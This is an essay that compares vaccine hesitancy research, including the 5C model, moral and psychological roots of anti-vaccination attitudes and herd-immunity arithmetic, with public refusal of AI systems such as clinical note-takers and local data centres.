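# What vaccine hesitancy research predicts about public refusal of AI systems

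## What vaccine hesitancy is, and what counts as refusing AI

Vaccine hesitancy is indecision about, or reluctance towards, an available vaccine. Vaccine refusal is turning that vaccine down. Researchers have studied both for decades, asking why some parents put off a child's measles injection, how much of this comes from distrust of doctors and governments, and which messages change what people do. The public reaction to artificial intelligence (AI) clearly resembles this, as many people distrust AI, some avoid it, and some organise to keep it out of their town. If the resemblance is more than superficial, the vaccine research should help oversight bodies, the public and private organisations that test, audit or regulate AI systems or their makers. Otherwise, relying on it could badly mislead them.

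### From an act to a state of mind

The best-known definition of vaccine hesitancy is "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccines despite availability of vaccine services". It comes from the Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy (2014) of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), which advises the World Health Organization (WHO).

Under the last part of that definition, a mother whose clinic has run out of vaccine, or is a day's travel away, is not hesitant merely because her child has missed a dose. The group therefore warned against inferring hesitancy from vaccination rates. *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North* (2021) gives an example of the mistake. Researchers in Michigan found the lowest childhood vaccination rates in Detroit's wealthy white suburbs, and rates nearly as low in mostly Black inner-city neighbourhoods. They attributed the suburban rates to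 hesitancy and the inner-city rates to poor access to healthcare, without asking whether the inner-city parents also had doubts about vaccines.

The first half of the definition caused more trouble because it defines hesitancy as delay or refusal, which are behaviors. An early draft, the SAGE Vaccine Hesitancy Working Group's *What influences vaccine acceptance* (2013), also called hesitancy "a behavior", yet it counted as hesitant some people who accept every vaccine but worry about it. The 2014 wording excludes these people. It also makes the claim that hesitancy causes refusal nearly circular, because refusal is part of the definition.

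WHO's *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022) replaced the definition. Hesitancy became a "motivational state of being conflicted about, or opposed to, getting vaccinated", separate from whatever the person goes on to do, so that researchers could measure the two apart. WHO also separated hesitancy from low confidence. Confidence is the belief that vaccines work, are safe and belong to a trustworthy medical system; a lack of it may feed hesitancy, but so may other things. (The 5C model, a widely used account of the causes, lists confidence, complacency, constraints, calculation and collective responsibility.)

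Many people who doubt vaccines still accept them. *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North* estimates that 20 to 40 percent of American parents of small children have some uncertainty about vaccines, depending on how strictly one counts, but only 2 to 3 percent refuse childhood vaccines. In one national telephone survey, Hispanic parents worried more than other groups about serious side effects, yet they were more likely to follow their doctor's advice and less likely ever to have refused a vaccine. The book takes this as a sign of disempowerment, since people with little money or standing may vaccinate despite their doubts. High vaccination rates are therefore weak evidence that people are content.

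### How the field arose

People have objected to vaccination since Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but England's organised movement against it began when vaccination became compulsory. Newsom Kerr (2025), in *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’*, traces the movement to the Vaccination Act of 1853, which required parents to have infants vaccinated. An 1867 amendment tightened enforcement through prosecutions and fines. In 1885 at least 80,000 people gathered in Leicester and hanged Jenner in effigy, and in 1898 Parliament allowed parents to claim a conscientious exemption. By then roughly a third of infants in England and Wales went unvaccinated at the required age, up from less than 5% in 1873.

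Britain had a vaccine scare a century later. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues linking the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The study included 12 children, and Wakefield had taken undisclosed money from a lawyer suing vaccine makers, according to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*. Larger studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Uptake of the first dose in the United Kingdom had already fallen from 95% in 1995 to about 80% in 2003, according to Torracinta, Tanner and Vanderslott (2021), in *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*.

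Until about 2012, researchers mostly counted who accepted vaccines and who refused them. SAGE set up its working group on hesitancy that year, after reports of reluctance from both rich and poor countries. WHO's *Ten threats to global health in 2019* (2019) listed hesitancy alongside air pollution, Ebola and drug-resistant infections. COVID-19 arrived within a year, and a large body of research on hesitancy followed.

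### Three kinds of AI refusal

"Refusing AI" covers at least three different things: declining to use it, declining to be subject to it, and acting to stop its deployment.

A retired teacher who writes her own letters and has never opened a chatbot may simply not be interested in one, and it is a stretch to call that refusal. Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, found that about half of American adults never use one. In a later Pew Research Center analysis, reported in *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015), the journal version of the SAGE definition, similarly notes that low hesitancy need not mean high demand. A count of non-users is therefore weak evidence of refusal unless someone also asks them why they don't use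 chatbots and whether they have ever seriously considered it.

A patient may say no when a doctor wants AI software to listen to the appointment and write up the notes, or a father may ask the school to have a teacher, not a program, mark his daughter's essays. These cases come closest to vaccine refusal, because a professional offers a particular thing at a particular moment and somebody turns it down. The useful evidence is a record of how many people received the offer and how many declined. The offer has to be real, because a hospital that never tells patients about the software will record no refusals. With vaccines, the usual mistake is to overlook that uptake was low because people could not get the vaccine. High uptake of AI in hospitals and schools may instead reflect that people had no way to opt out.

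Residents who pack a council meeting to stop a data centre want to settle the matter for everyone, and they may still use AI themselves. National figures are consistent with this. InternetUA's *Користувачі дедалі критичніше ставляться до ШІ, але частіше ним користуються* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on rising criticism of AI alongside rising use, cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults would oppose a new AI data centre in their area. Their reasons could as easily be noise, water or electricity bills as distrust of the technology, and for most respondents the question was hypothetical. Planning decisions, votes, lawsuits and cancelled projects are better evidence, as are the reasons opponents give in them. The nearest vaccine parallel is the crowd in Leicester, not the undecided parent at the clinic. *Vaccine communication*, a review of how health bodies talk about vaccines,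 likewise distinguishes hesitancy from both outright refusal and organised activism.

Vaccine hesitancy is measured against an expected level of acceptance, which has no counterpart in any of the three. The SAGE Working Group described hesitancy as acceptance lower than one would expect, given the services on offer and a goal for coverage. Health authorities can set such a goal because the evidence for routine vaccines is overwhelming. No authority has a target for the share of adults who should use a chatbot, and "AI" covers many products with different safety records. Calling someone "AI hesitant" assumes that acceptance is the right answer, which may be true for some systems but is plainly false for others.

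### Trust and trustworthiness, authority and legitimacy

Few people can check a vaccine for themselves, and fewer still can check a large AI model, so most have to rely on others. In *Toward trustworthy COVID-19 interventions*, Bray, Jervis and colleagues (2024) define trust as a willingness to defer to others, at some risk of harm to oneself, on matters beyond one's own knowledge and power. They distinguish trust in the vaccine, in the doctor or nurse who gives it, and in the companies, agencies and governments behind it (institutional trust). They add that withholding trust is sometimes rational, because misplaced trust can cause harm.

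Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, is whether a person or body deserves to be trusted. People judge it from what they can see, which may have little to do with whether trust is deserved. Bray and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 27 people who had helped to run COVID-19 testing and vaccine events in Oklahoma. Community partners saw the local universities as trustworthy because of their academic credentials, their proximity and their popular sports teams. A popular team may well draw people to an event, but unlike academic credentials, which are some evidence that a university understands vaccines, it is no evidence of that knowledge.

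The same split applies to AI. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that distrust of an AI system can be justified, and may even be a virtue, partly because a human overseer who does not expect the system to fail will not be ready to step in when it does. The paper considers the objection that distrustful people will forgo useful systems and hold up everybody else, but concludes that the delay is worth it for many present uses of AI. That is plausible for software that ranks job applicants on doubtful grounds, but much less plausible for a well-tested tool that finds tumours early, where delay also harms people. The objection is stronger because the paper counts as healthy some unease that people cannot yet give reasons for. Still, distrust can be justified, so a campaign that raises trust in an AI system does good only if the system deserves it, whereas a vaccine campaign can usually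 assume that the vaccine deserves trust.

Legitimacy, the standing of a body that claims authority over others, can similarly be perceived or justified. An oversight body has perceived legitimacy when the public accepts its authority. It has justified legitimacy when it has a good claim to that authority, such as a lawful mandate, competent staff, independence from the companies it inspects, and a way for people to challenge its decisions. If customers accept the seal of approval of an auditor paid by an AI company, the auditor has perceived legitimacy but little justified legitimacy. A competent, independent regulator has justified legitimacy even if half the country ignores its rulings, but its perceived legitimacy is low.

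According to Newsom Kerr, Victorian doctors assumed that expertise would produce public confidence by itself, and many thought it beneath them to argue with opponents of vaccination. John Simon, the government's senior medical officer, held that overcoming popular distrust was a job for the law, not for doctors. The doctors were right that vaccination protected against smallpox, but the movement against it still grew.

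### Four things "predict" could mean

The claim that vaccine research predicts AI refusal could mean any of four things, and each could be true while the others are false.

It could mean that the same causes, such as distrust of the institutions behind a product or a feeling of not needing it, turn people against both vaccines and AI. This does not require the same individuals to refuse both. Distrust may lead someone who thinks well of software companies but not drug companies to refuse only a vaccine, and lead a neighbour with the opposite views to refuse only AI.

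The same people may refuse both vaccines and AI systems. If so, a person who declined a COVID-19 vaccine should be more likely than average to decline the use of note-taking software at the doctor's. This overlap would be useful to know about, but it would not by itself establish a common cause, since age, politics or religion might influence each choice for separate reasons.

A third meaning is that the messages that persuade people to vaccinate would also persuade them to accept an AI system. There is reason to doubt this even before looking at any experiment. WHO described health workers as the most trusted advisers on vaccination, and much practical advice relies on them. It is not obvious who would fill that role for a chatbot, let alone for a data centre.

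The last meaning concerns institutions. If governments or employers compel people to use AI, or to submit to it, does organised resistance follow, as it did after 1853? If a company or regulator fails badly and in public, does trust fall as it did in the MMR scare, and do people also lose trust in systems that had no part in the failure? This may be the most useful kind of prediction for oversight bodies, because they have some control over how they compel people and respond to failure.

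SAGE suggested that its approach to vaccine hesitancy might also suit reproductive health. The approach is to find the hesitant groups, diagnose the causes of their hesitancy, and fit the response to those causes. *Recognizing and Addressing the Contraceptive Hesitancy-Acceptability Continuum* takes up that suggestion for contraception. This borrows only a procedure, and a health department could follow it faithfully and still find that contraceptive hesitancy has very different causes from vaccine hesitancy. The claim that vaccine findings predict AI refusal is bolder and more testable because it applies the findings themselves.

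### What surveys, experiments and case histories can show

Surveys can show how common an attitude is and what correlates with it, but they are poor at showing causes, and they record what people say rather than what they do. *Risk Awareness as a Key Determinant of Early Vaccine Uptake*, a study of mpox vaccination in an Italian region, notes that intentions do not always match behaviour and that most studies of vaccine acceptance have measured intentions. Attitudes can also fail to predict behaviour. Torracinta and colleagues cite research from Greece in which the number of siblings and the father's education were the strongest predictors of missed vaccinations, while parents' beliefs predicted little.

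Researchers can check survey answers against behavior, though this takes a lot of work. The WHO working group that built a survey on childhood vaccination cut 259 candidate questions to 20 and put those to 1,819 parents and carers in six countries. It then checked, among other things, whether the answers were associated with the children having received all their recommended vaccines. An AI survey would need a similar check against usage logs or records of people opting out.

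Randomised experiments are much better at establishing cause. Researchers randomly choose who sees a message, so any difference between the groups afterwards that is larger than chance would produce comes from the message. But an experiment usually tests only a few messages over a short time, and it often records answers on a screen rather than visits to a clinic. Researchers also cannot randomly assign a scandal or a national mandate to half a country.

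For those, we have only case histories. They show real institutions under pressure, but many things change at once, and it is easy to mistake any one of them for the decisive cause. A comparison area helps to separate their effects. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* describes how the *South Wales Evening Post* campaigned for three months against the MMR vaccine, after which uptake in the area it served fell significantly relative to the local average. The newspaper's readers may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it is much better than the national decline alone, which could not separate the newspaper's effect from that of the general alarm.

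## The five psychological causes of vaccine hesitancy, applied to AI

The SAGE Working Group thought distrust was only one of several reasons people put off vaccines. *Vaccine hesitancy* names confidence, complacency and convenience, which researchers call the 3C model. A parent may distrust the vaccine, think the disease is no threat, or never find the time to go to the clinic. If people's reasons for avoiding AI are as varied, a campaign to build trust in AI won't address many of them.

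### From three Cs to five

The psychologist Cornelia Betsch and her colleagues first added calculation, meaning that a person searches extensively for information before deciding. *Beyond confidence* (Betsch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) then renamed convenience "constraints", because critics had objected that the old word blamed parents for obstacles the health system had created. The paper also added collective responsibility, the willingness to protect others by getting vaccinated. This idea came partly from the 5A taxonomy, a rival list of causes that included awareness of the social benefits of vaccination.

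To measure the causes, researchers asked 1,445 Germans to respond to 35 draft statements and kept the statements whose answers clustered together. They revised the list with a sample of 1,003 Germans that matched the population by age and gender, then tested an English version on 350 American parents. The final questionnaire has three statements for each cause, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each cause gets its own score, and there is no total because the five causes don't reflect a single attitude.

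In the second German study, confidence explained 8% of the variation in how many recommended vaccines people had received, and adding the other four causes raised this only to 11%. The five causes were better at predicting whether people had received a particular vaccine, but which causes mattered varied by vaccine and by group. Among Germans over 60, all five predicted flu vaccination when the statements mentioned flu by name. Among the American parents, only confidence predicted flu vaccination, while constraints and calculation predicted whether their child had received the MMR vaccine. Betsch and colleagues ran many tests, and after they corrected for this, only the link between confidence and flu vaccination remained statistically significant among these American results.

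Later surveys show a similar pattern. *Association of vaccine intention against COVID-19 using the 5C Scale* (Block Ngaybe, Mantina and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 924 adults in Arizona. Confidence had the strongest association with intending to get a COVID-19 vaccine, followed by collective responsibility and then complacency, which was associated with lower intention. *Assessing psychological antecedents of vaccination in family health center visitors* (Özbaş, Tokatlı Doğan and Baran Aksakal, 2026) reports interviews with 1,712 adults in Ankara, 44% of whom would hesitate or refuse to get vaccinated even when it was necessary. Confidence and collective responsibility were associated with willingness to get vaccinated, and calculation with reluctance. Complacency and constraints did not remain in the final analysis.

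All of this evidence is correlational. Betsch and colleagues asked about attitudes and past vaccinations in the same survey, so some people may have become confident because they had been vaccinated without trouble. The 5C model is still a useful checklist, but the evidence that each C causes hesitancy is much weaker than readers might assume from the list.

### One patient, five questions

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about trouble sleeping. The doctor first asks for permission to use an AI note-taker, software that listens to the conversation and drafts the medical record for the doctor to check. Clinics commonly accept a spoken yes, according to MedBound Times. If she declines, the doctor will probably type the notes instead. The table shows one statement for each C from the vaccine questionnaire, rewritten to fit her situation.

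| Cause | Statement about vaccines | Equivalent for the AI note-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "I am completely confident that vaccines are safe." | I am completely confident that the note-taker is safe. |
| Complacency | "Vaccination is unnecessary because vaccine-preventable diseases are not common anymore." | The note-taker is unnecessary because doctors rarely get their notes wrong. |
| Constraints | "Everyday stress prevents me from getting vaccinated." | Everyday stress prevents me from agreeing to the note-taker. |
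| Calculation | "For each and every vaccination, I closely consider whether it is useful for me." | Each time a doctor offers the note-taker, I closely consider whether it is useful for me. |
| Collective responsibility | "When everyone is vaccinated, I don't have to get vaccinated, too." (disagreement scores high) | When everyone else accepts the note-taker, I don't have to accept it, too. |

The rewritten statements on confidence and calculation make sense. The one on constraints is odd because saying yes takes only a second, and the one on collective responsibility is even odder.

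*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (2025) reports a survey of patients at the University of California, Davis, before its clinics introduced an AI note-taker. Of 1,893 patients, 48% expected it to improve the visit, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make the visit worse. These percentages are rough, because only about a fifth of the patients who were emailed the survey completed it, and 87% of those were over 50. They also reflect opinions about something the patients had not yet tried.

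### Confidence presumes that experts agree

Confidence covers trust in the vaccine, in the health service and its staff, and in the motives of the people who decide which vaccines are needed. At the clinic, the patient may have similar doubts about whether the software will record her words correctly, whether her doctor will check the draft, and what the company will do with the recording. In the Davis survey, 39% of the comments about concerns were about accuracy and 15% about privacy. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) studied 103 patients and 18 clinicians at a large urban health centre and found that patients' comfort depended partly on trust in their clinician.

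People do seem to judge an AI product by the people and institutions around it, as they judge a vaccine. But low confidence isn't necessarily an error to correct. Betsch and colleagues checked their confidence scale against a test of vaccine knowledge and found that people who knew more were more confident. They could do this because the correct answers were known. A similar test for the note-taker could ask who may listen to the recording, but it would be hard to include a question on how often the software makes harmful mistakes. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that a review of 27 papers found only limited evidence on the risks of these tools, though clinics in Britain and the United States already use them widely.

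Scientists don't see vaccines as entirely free of controversy either. In *How Scientists View Vaccine Hesitancy*, Welch, Johnson and colleagues (2023) asked 316 American biologists and public health academics how much controversy there was in the scientific community over the value of approved vaccines. 27% answered none at all, 51% not very much, and 22% at least some. The question was about controversy among colleagues, not the respondents' own doubts, and few of the scientists invited took part.

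AI experts agree much less about AI than doctors do about vaccines. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Only 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Still, just 17% of the public did, a gap that superficially resembles the one between doctors and anxious parents. The gap was wider on personal benefit, which 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected.

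But 56% is a small majority, and the experts' views differed widely by sex and employer. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. On several dangers, the experts were about as worried as the public. Some 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both groups also worried more about too little regulation than too much.

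A person who avoids chatbots because they may give wrong answers therefore agrees with most of these experts about the risk, though not necessarily about what to do. Someone who expects AI to lead to fewer jobs disagrees with most of them, since only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public. It is unclear whose expertise counts on this question, because people who know how to train a model don't necessarily understand labour economics. Both surveys are from 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then, so the exact percentages may be different now. The expert sample also represents only those who replied.

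The comparison with vaccines works better for individual AI products than for AI as a whole. Experts could agree that a particular AI note-taker makes fewer serious errors than a tired doctor, even while disagreeing about nearly everything else in AI. Researchers could then measure people's confidence in that product against the expert view, which they can't do for confidence in AI in general.

### Complacency presumes a disease

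In the 5C model, a complacent person sees little risk in the disease and so no need for the vaccine. In the German study, people who scored high on complacency tended to feel invulnerable and to see less threat in infectious diseases. Among people over 60, those with high scores were also less likely to have had a flu vaccine. Successful vaccination makes people more complacent. *Increasing Vaccination* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2017), a review of the psychology of vaccination, points out that people no longer worry about diseases they have never seen.

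An unvaccinated child can catch measles whether or not the parents think about the risk. The AI note-taker doesn't protect patients from anything as dangerous. It is supposed to solve the problem of doctors typing through the whole appointment, and 23% of the comments on current note-taking in the Davis survey complained that this felt impersonal. But 71% of patients already felt heard, at least somewhat. If our patient is one of them, she may turn the software down because she doesn't need it, and calling her complacent would assume that she has misjudged a danger.

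For AI, "low perceived need" is a better name than "complacency" because it leaves open whether the person is right. It also covers adults who don't use chatbots because they aren't interested. People deciding whether to get vaccinated weigh their fear of the disease against their fear of the injection. Someone who declines an AI product is usually giving up a benefit rather than protection from a danger, so the only thing to fear is the product itself.

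Some people who refuse AI are complacent in the full sense. One example is a patient who feels healthy and so refuses a well-tested program that spots tumours on scans, even though it protects against something deadly. An office worker who ignores AI may also underestimate the risk of losing his job to somebody who uses it. Unlike the risk of catching measles, which other people's vaccinations do not create, this risk exists only if other people take up AI.

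### Constraints that get in the way of saying no

Constraints include distance, cost, lack of time, and difficulty understanding what is offered. They were associated with lower flu vaccination among older Germans and lower MMR vaccination among the children of American parents. For AI that people must seek out, the counterparts include a subscription fee, an old phone, poor English, or not knowing what to type. A person held back by these may have no objection to AI.

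At the clinic, constraints make it harder to refuse than to accept. The software is ready and the doctor is waiting, so a patient who refuses has to interrupt, may seem difficult, and must accept that her doctor will spend the visit typing. Patients in the Davis survey preferred early notice, with 43% wanting to hear about the note-taker when they made the appointment. That would give them time to think and a less awkward moment to decline. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* also calls for meaningful opportunities to refuse, partly because some respondents opposed the technology under any circumstances.

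She can also accept the note-taker and then withhold information. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026), a report on the study by Lawrence and colleagues, reports that patients were more likely to censor themselves on mental health, sexual health and illegal activity. If our patient accepts the note-taker but doesn't mention that she drinks to get to sleep, the clinic will count her as a success. Unlike a dose of vaccine, which works the same however grudgingly someone accepts it, an AI note-taker works less well when patients leave things out.

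### Calculation when nobody has done the sums

People who score high on calculation study the risks and benefits before they decide. In the first German study, they knew less about vaccines than others did and thought vaccines were riskier. Betsch and colleagues suspected that long searches turn up more material from opponents of vaccination. But among the American parents, those with higher scores were more likely to have a child who had received the MMR vaccine, so the effect of searching presumably depends on what people find.

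A patient who looks up AI note-takers will find mostly company brochures and warnings about hackers. According to HTN, 74.9% of patients were comfortable with the software, rising to 81.6% with basic information about it. In a sample of 103, that is a difference of about seven people. It is also weak evidence of what a patient would conclude after an evening of reading.

Calculation describes what people do with AI quite well, but it is much less clearly a problem there than with vaccines. For a routine vaccine, expert committees have already weighed the benefits against the risks for millions of people, so a parent who does the same is mostly repeating their work, and probably doing it worse. Many AI products have had no comparable review, so our patient's questions could be the most careful assessment the product gets at that clinic. The software may also change with the next update, which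 is one reason to ask patients for consent more than once.

### Collective responsibility and the arithmetic of infection

Vaccination protects people who have not had the vaccine, and the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Suppose that a share *v* of the population is immune and that people mix at random. Then a share *v* of those potential infections cannot happen, and each case infects

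R0 × (1 − *v*)

other people. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, which means that

*v* > 1 − 1/R0.

This is the herd-immunity threshold. For measles, with an R0 of 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. An R0 of 5 gives 80% and an R0 of 10 gives 90%, the range Brewer and colleagues describe as typical. Coverage must be higher than the threshold if the vaccine sometimes fails. If the measles vaccine protects 97% of those who get it, coverage must reach about 96%.

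Near the herd immunity threshold, a modest fall in vaccination coverage can do great damage. If 95% of people are immune, each measles case infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak fades, but if only 80% are immune, each case infects three and the outbreak grows.

The same arithmetic creates a temptation to free-ride, which means skipping vaccination and relying on other people's. Suppose the time and worry of vaccinating a child amount to a burden *c*, infection would do harm *L*, and the chance of infection is *p*. A parent who cares only about their own child will vaccinate if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. But *p* shrinks as coverage rises, and close to the threshold it is almost zero. If vaccination is any burden at all, some of these parents will stop before the population reaches the threshold, unless collective responsibility keeps them vaccinating. Brewer and colleagues caution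 that most experiments on free-riding and altruism have used imaginary scenarios, so it is uncertain how much either affects real vaccinations.

In the clinic example, 93% of patients accepting the note-taker does not protect the other 7% from anything, and our patient's refusal does not make the next patient's notes less accurate. Some technologies, such as telephones, do become more useful as more people join, but the benefit goes mainly to those who join, so a free-rider gains little.

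By contrast, the side effects of AI use on other people are often harmful. If our patient explains that she can't sleep because of her husband's gambling, the software records his troubles too, without anyone asking him. A student who has AI polish every essay may raise the standard the teacher applies to the rest of the class. Many people worry about such effects. McClain and colleagues found that 57% of the American public were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, and 56% about job losses. One person can't avoid those harms just by not using AI.

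Refusal can even protect other people. If almost every patient accepts the software, a clinic may stop offering appointments without it, and a patient who wants to avoid it for one sensitive visit will have no way to do so. The threshold here is a minimum number of refusers, and the free-riders are the patients who accept the AI every time but count on others to keep the human option open.

For some uses, however, declining AI does put others at risk. A driver who switches off automatic emergency braking endangers pedestrians, and a radiologist who ignores a proven tool for finding tumours may miss one. Refusing the note-taker might also count, since one patient at Davis hoped it would let doctors see more people and so shorten the wait for an appointment. The closest parallel to infection is in computer security. A malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine has an R0. If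 an AI tool can repair the flaw that the program exploits, each unrepaired machine helps the program spread, and the threshold formula applies.

This reply is right about those uses, provided there is good evidence that the system works. But the duty it supports falls mostly on professionals and organisations, such as the radiologist or the company that runs the servers, and doesn't give a retired teacher a reason to use a chatbot. Outside computer security, each refusal also tends to add roughly the same amount of harm, so there is no threshold like the 93% to justify a national target for uptake. Of the five causes, collective responsibility applies least well to AI, and an appeal to "do your part" by using it would usually be unjustified.

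### What people think, and what is easy to do

The 5C questionnaire measures what people think and feel about vaccination. Even its statements on constraints are about how inconvenient vaccination feels. Brewer and colleagues organised the research around three ways to increase vaccination: changing what people think and feel, changing the social influences on them, and changing their behaviour directly.

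Hundreds of studies link people's thoughts and feelings to whether they get vaccinated. People who think they are at risk of a disease, or expect to regret skipping the vaccine, get vaccinated more often, and people who worry about safety do so less often. But few randomised trials managed to change these beliefs, and those that did hardly increased vaccination. People also tend to do what those around them do about vaccines, but few trials tested whether this could be used to raise uptake. Direct steps such as reminders, ready-made appointments, incentives and requirements were tested in the most trials and worked best.

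Beliefs predict behaviour well, but trying to change behaviour through them works poorly. One reason may be that a leaflet is too weak to shift a belief someone has held for years. Some of the correlation may also exist because vaccination changes beliefs. *What Works to Increase Vaccination Uptake*, Brewer's shorter account of the model, says that vaccination can raise a person's confidence. And many people who miss a vaccine already want it, so they need a reminder or a nearby clinic rather than an argument.

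Brewer considers the doctor's recommendation the most potent influence, but it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings. It may reassure people, tell them what is normal, or get them vaccinated while they are in the room. It is similarly unclear why our patient agrees to the note-taker. She may trust the software, trust her doctor, or just want to get on with the appointment.

WHO adapted the model into its behavioural and social drivers framework, which has four parts. Thinking and feeling covers confidence and the perceived risk of disease. Social processes include the views of family and religious leaders, health workers' recommendations and gender equity. Motivation is the intention to get vaccinated, and WHO places hesitancy here. Practical issues include cost, access, and whether health workers treat people with respect. The 5C questionnaire doesn't measure respectful treatment,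 which matters for AI because a patient who expects the doctor to sigh may not feel free to refuse.

### Two predictions

If the vaccine research applies to AI, people who don't use it should give reasons that spread across several of the five Cs. Many should say that they don't need AI, find it hard to use or don't have time, and not only that they distrust it. The prediction fails if nearly all of them cite distrust of the technology or of the companies behind it. But the test would be too easy to pass if researchers counted every "I'm not interested" as complacency, since that answer may be perfectly sensible for AI. The five Cs also don't clearly cover people who think that using AI is simply wrong, an objection that moral accounts of refusal take more seriously. Even if the reasons vary, distrust could still be the best predictor of who abstains, as low confidence often is with vaccines.

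The research also predicts that practical changes will alter behaviour more than persuasion will. In a clinic, acceptance should depend more on whether the note-taker is on by default, and on when and how staff ask, than on a leaflet about its accuracy. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some clinics to change the procedure and others to hand out the leaflet. The effect should work in both directions, so a clear and early chance to decline should produce more refusals even if nobody's opinion has changed.

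The vaccine research also points to limits on this prediction. Reminders and easier access work largely because most people already want the vaccine. At Davis, 81% of patients were favourable or neutral towards the note-taker, so procedure could make a large difference among them, but it should have less effect on the 19% who expected harm. Incentives and requirements don't depend on people already wanting the vaccine, though Brewer notes that most such policies need public confidence in vaccination, so persuasion may matter indirectly. None of this should help much with residents who are fighting a data centre, because they have no existing wish for one that a reminder could prompt them to act on.

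## Moral conviction and distrust as explanations of refusal

Some psychologists think that people's stated objections to vaccines often rest on fears or convictions they don't mention, so answering the objections one at a time changes little. The same may be true of some objections to AI. Suppose a resident tells a council meeting that a planned data centre will use too much water. When the developer shows that it will recycle its water, she objects to the noise, and when the developer promises quieter fans, she objects to the effect on electricity bills. She may have a deeper objection that she hasn't mentioned, or she may simply have three good reasons.

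### The roots of an attitude

*The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) compares these attitudes to a tree, in which the leaves and branches are the objections people voice and the roots are the fears, worldviews and identities that make people want those objections to be true. Someone disgusted by needles has a motive to believe that vaccines are dangerous, because that would excuse them from the injection. Someone proud of never following the crowd has a motive to doubt whatever most doctors say. Both may accept weak evidence against vaccines and look for flaws in strong evidence for them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

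In 2016 Hornsey and colleagues surveyed 5,323 adults online in 24 countries, counting Hong Kong as a separate sample. Participants answered questions about four possible roots of opposition to vaccines, including conspiracy thinking and reactance, then said how worried they were about the safety and effectiveness of childhood vaccines. The questions on conspiracy thinking covered subjects unrelated to medicine, such as alleged plots behind the deaths of President Kennedy and Princess Diana. The researchers measured reactance, which is resistance provoked by a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose, with statements such as "I consider advice from others an intrusion."

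| Root | Correlation with anti-vaccination attitudes | Samples with a significant link | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy thinking | 0.33 | 25 of 25 | Belief that AI companies are hiding a plan |
| Reactance | 0.24 | 22 of 25 | Resentment of AI that an employer requires |
| Disgust at blood and needles | 0.20 | 17 of 25 | None obvious; perhaps unease at a machine that sounds human |
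| Individualist and hierarchical worldview | 0.19 | 20 of 25 | Dislike of government AI, or of government rules for AI |

These correlations are modest. Squaring the largest shows that conspiracy thinking accounts for about 11% of the variation in vaccine attitudes, although the figure was 17–27% in six Western countries, including Germany and the United States. Education had almost no correlation with vaccine attitudes. The survey also can't establish whether conspiracy thinking or vaccine attitudes came first. Hornsey and colleagues acknowledge that a parent might have a bad experience with a vaccine, look it up, and only then start to believe in conspiracies. They also measured attitudes rather than actual vaccination.

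*Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* (Holford, Fasce and colleagues, 2023) found that people who opposed vaccination tended to agree with every argument against it, whichever root the argument was supposed to come from. The study tested 1,250 people in Britain, using a list of 11 roots that earlier researchers had drawn from more than 2,000 arguments against vaccines. If different roots produced different objections, conspiracy-minded people should favour arguments about plots, and devout people should favour religious ones. But conspiracy thinking correlated almost as strongly with agreement with all the arguments together (0.59) as with agreement with the conspiracy arguments (0.60).

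This counts against the stronger version of the theory, in which a person's root can be inferred from the objections they accept. It is still compatible with a weaker version, in which certain traits make people more hostile to vaccines in general. If our resident ticks eighteen of twenty objections to data centres in an AI survey, the researcher learns how much she dislikes data centres but very little about why.

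Reactance is probably the easiest root to test for AI. If it explains refusal, people who score high on it should object more when an employer requires an AI tool than when the employer merely offers it, and the difference should be larger for them than for their colleagues. To measure conspiracy thinking, researchers should keep the questions about Kennedy and Diana rather than replace them with questions about AI companies, because some suspicions about those companies are correct and holding them does not make someone a conspiracy theorist.

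### Purity and liberty

Moral foundations theory offers a different account. According to the theory, people's judgements of right and wrong begin as quick intuitions about six matters: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. People differ in how much weight they give each. For *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy* (2017), Amin, Bednarczyk and colleagues asked 1,007 American parents about all six and about their doubts over vaccines. The survey's purity statements included "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural," and its liberty statements included "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

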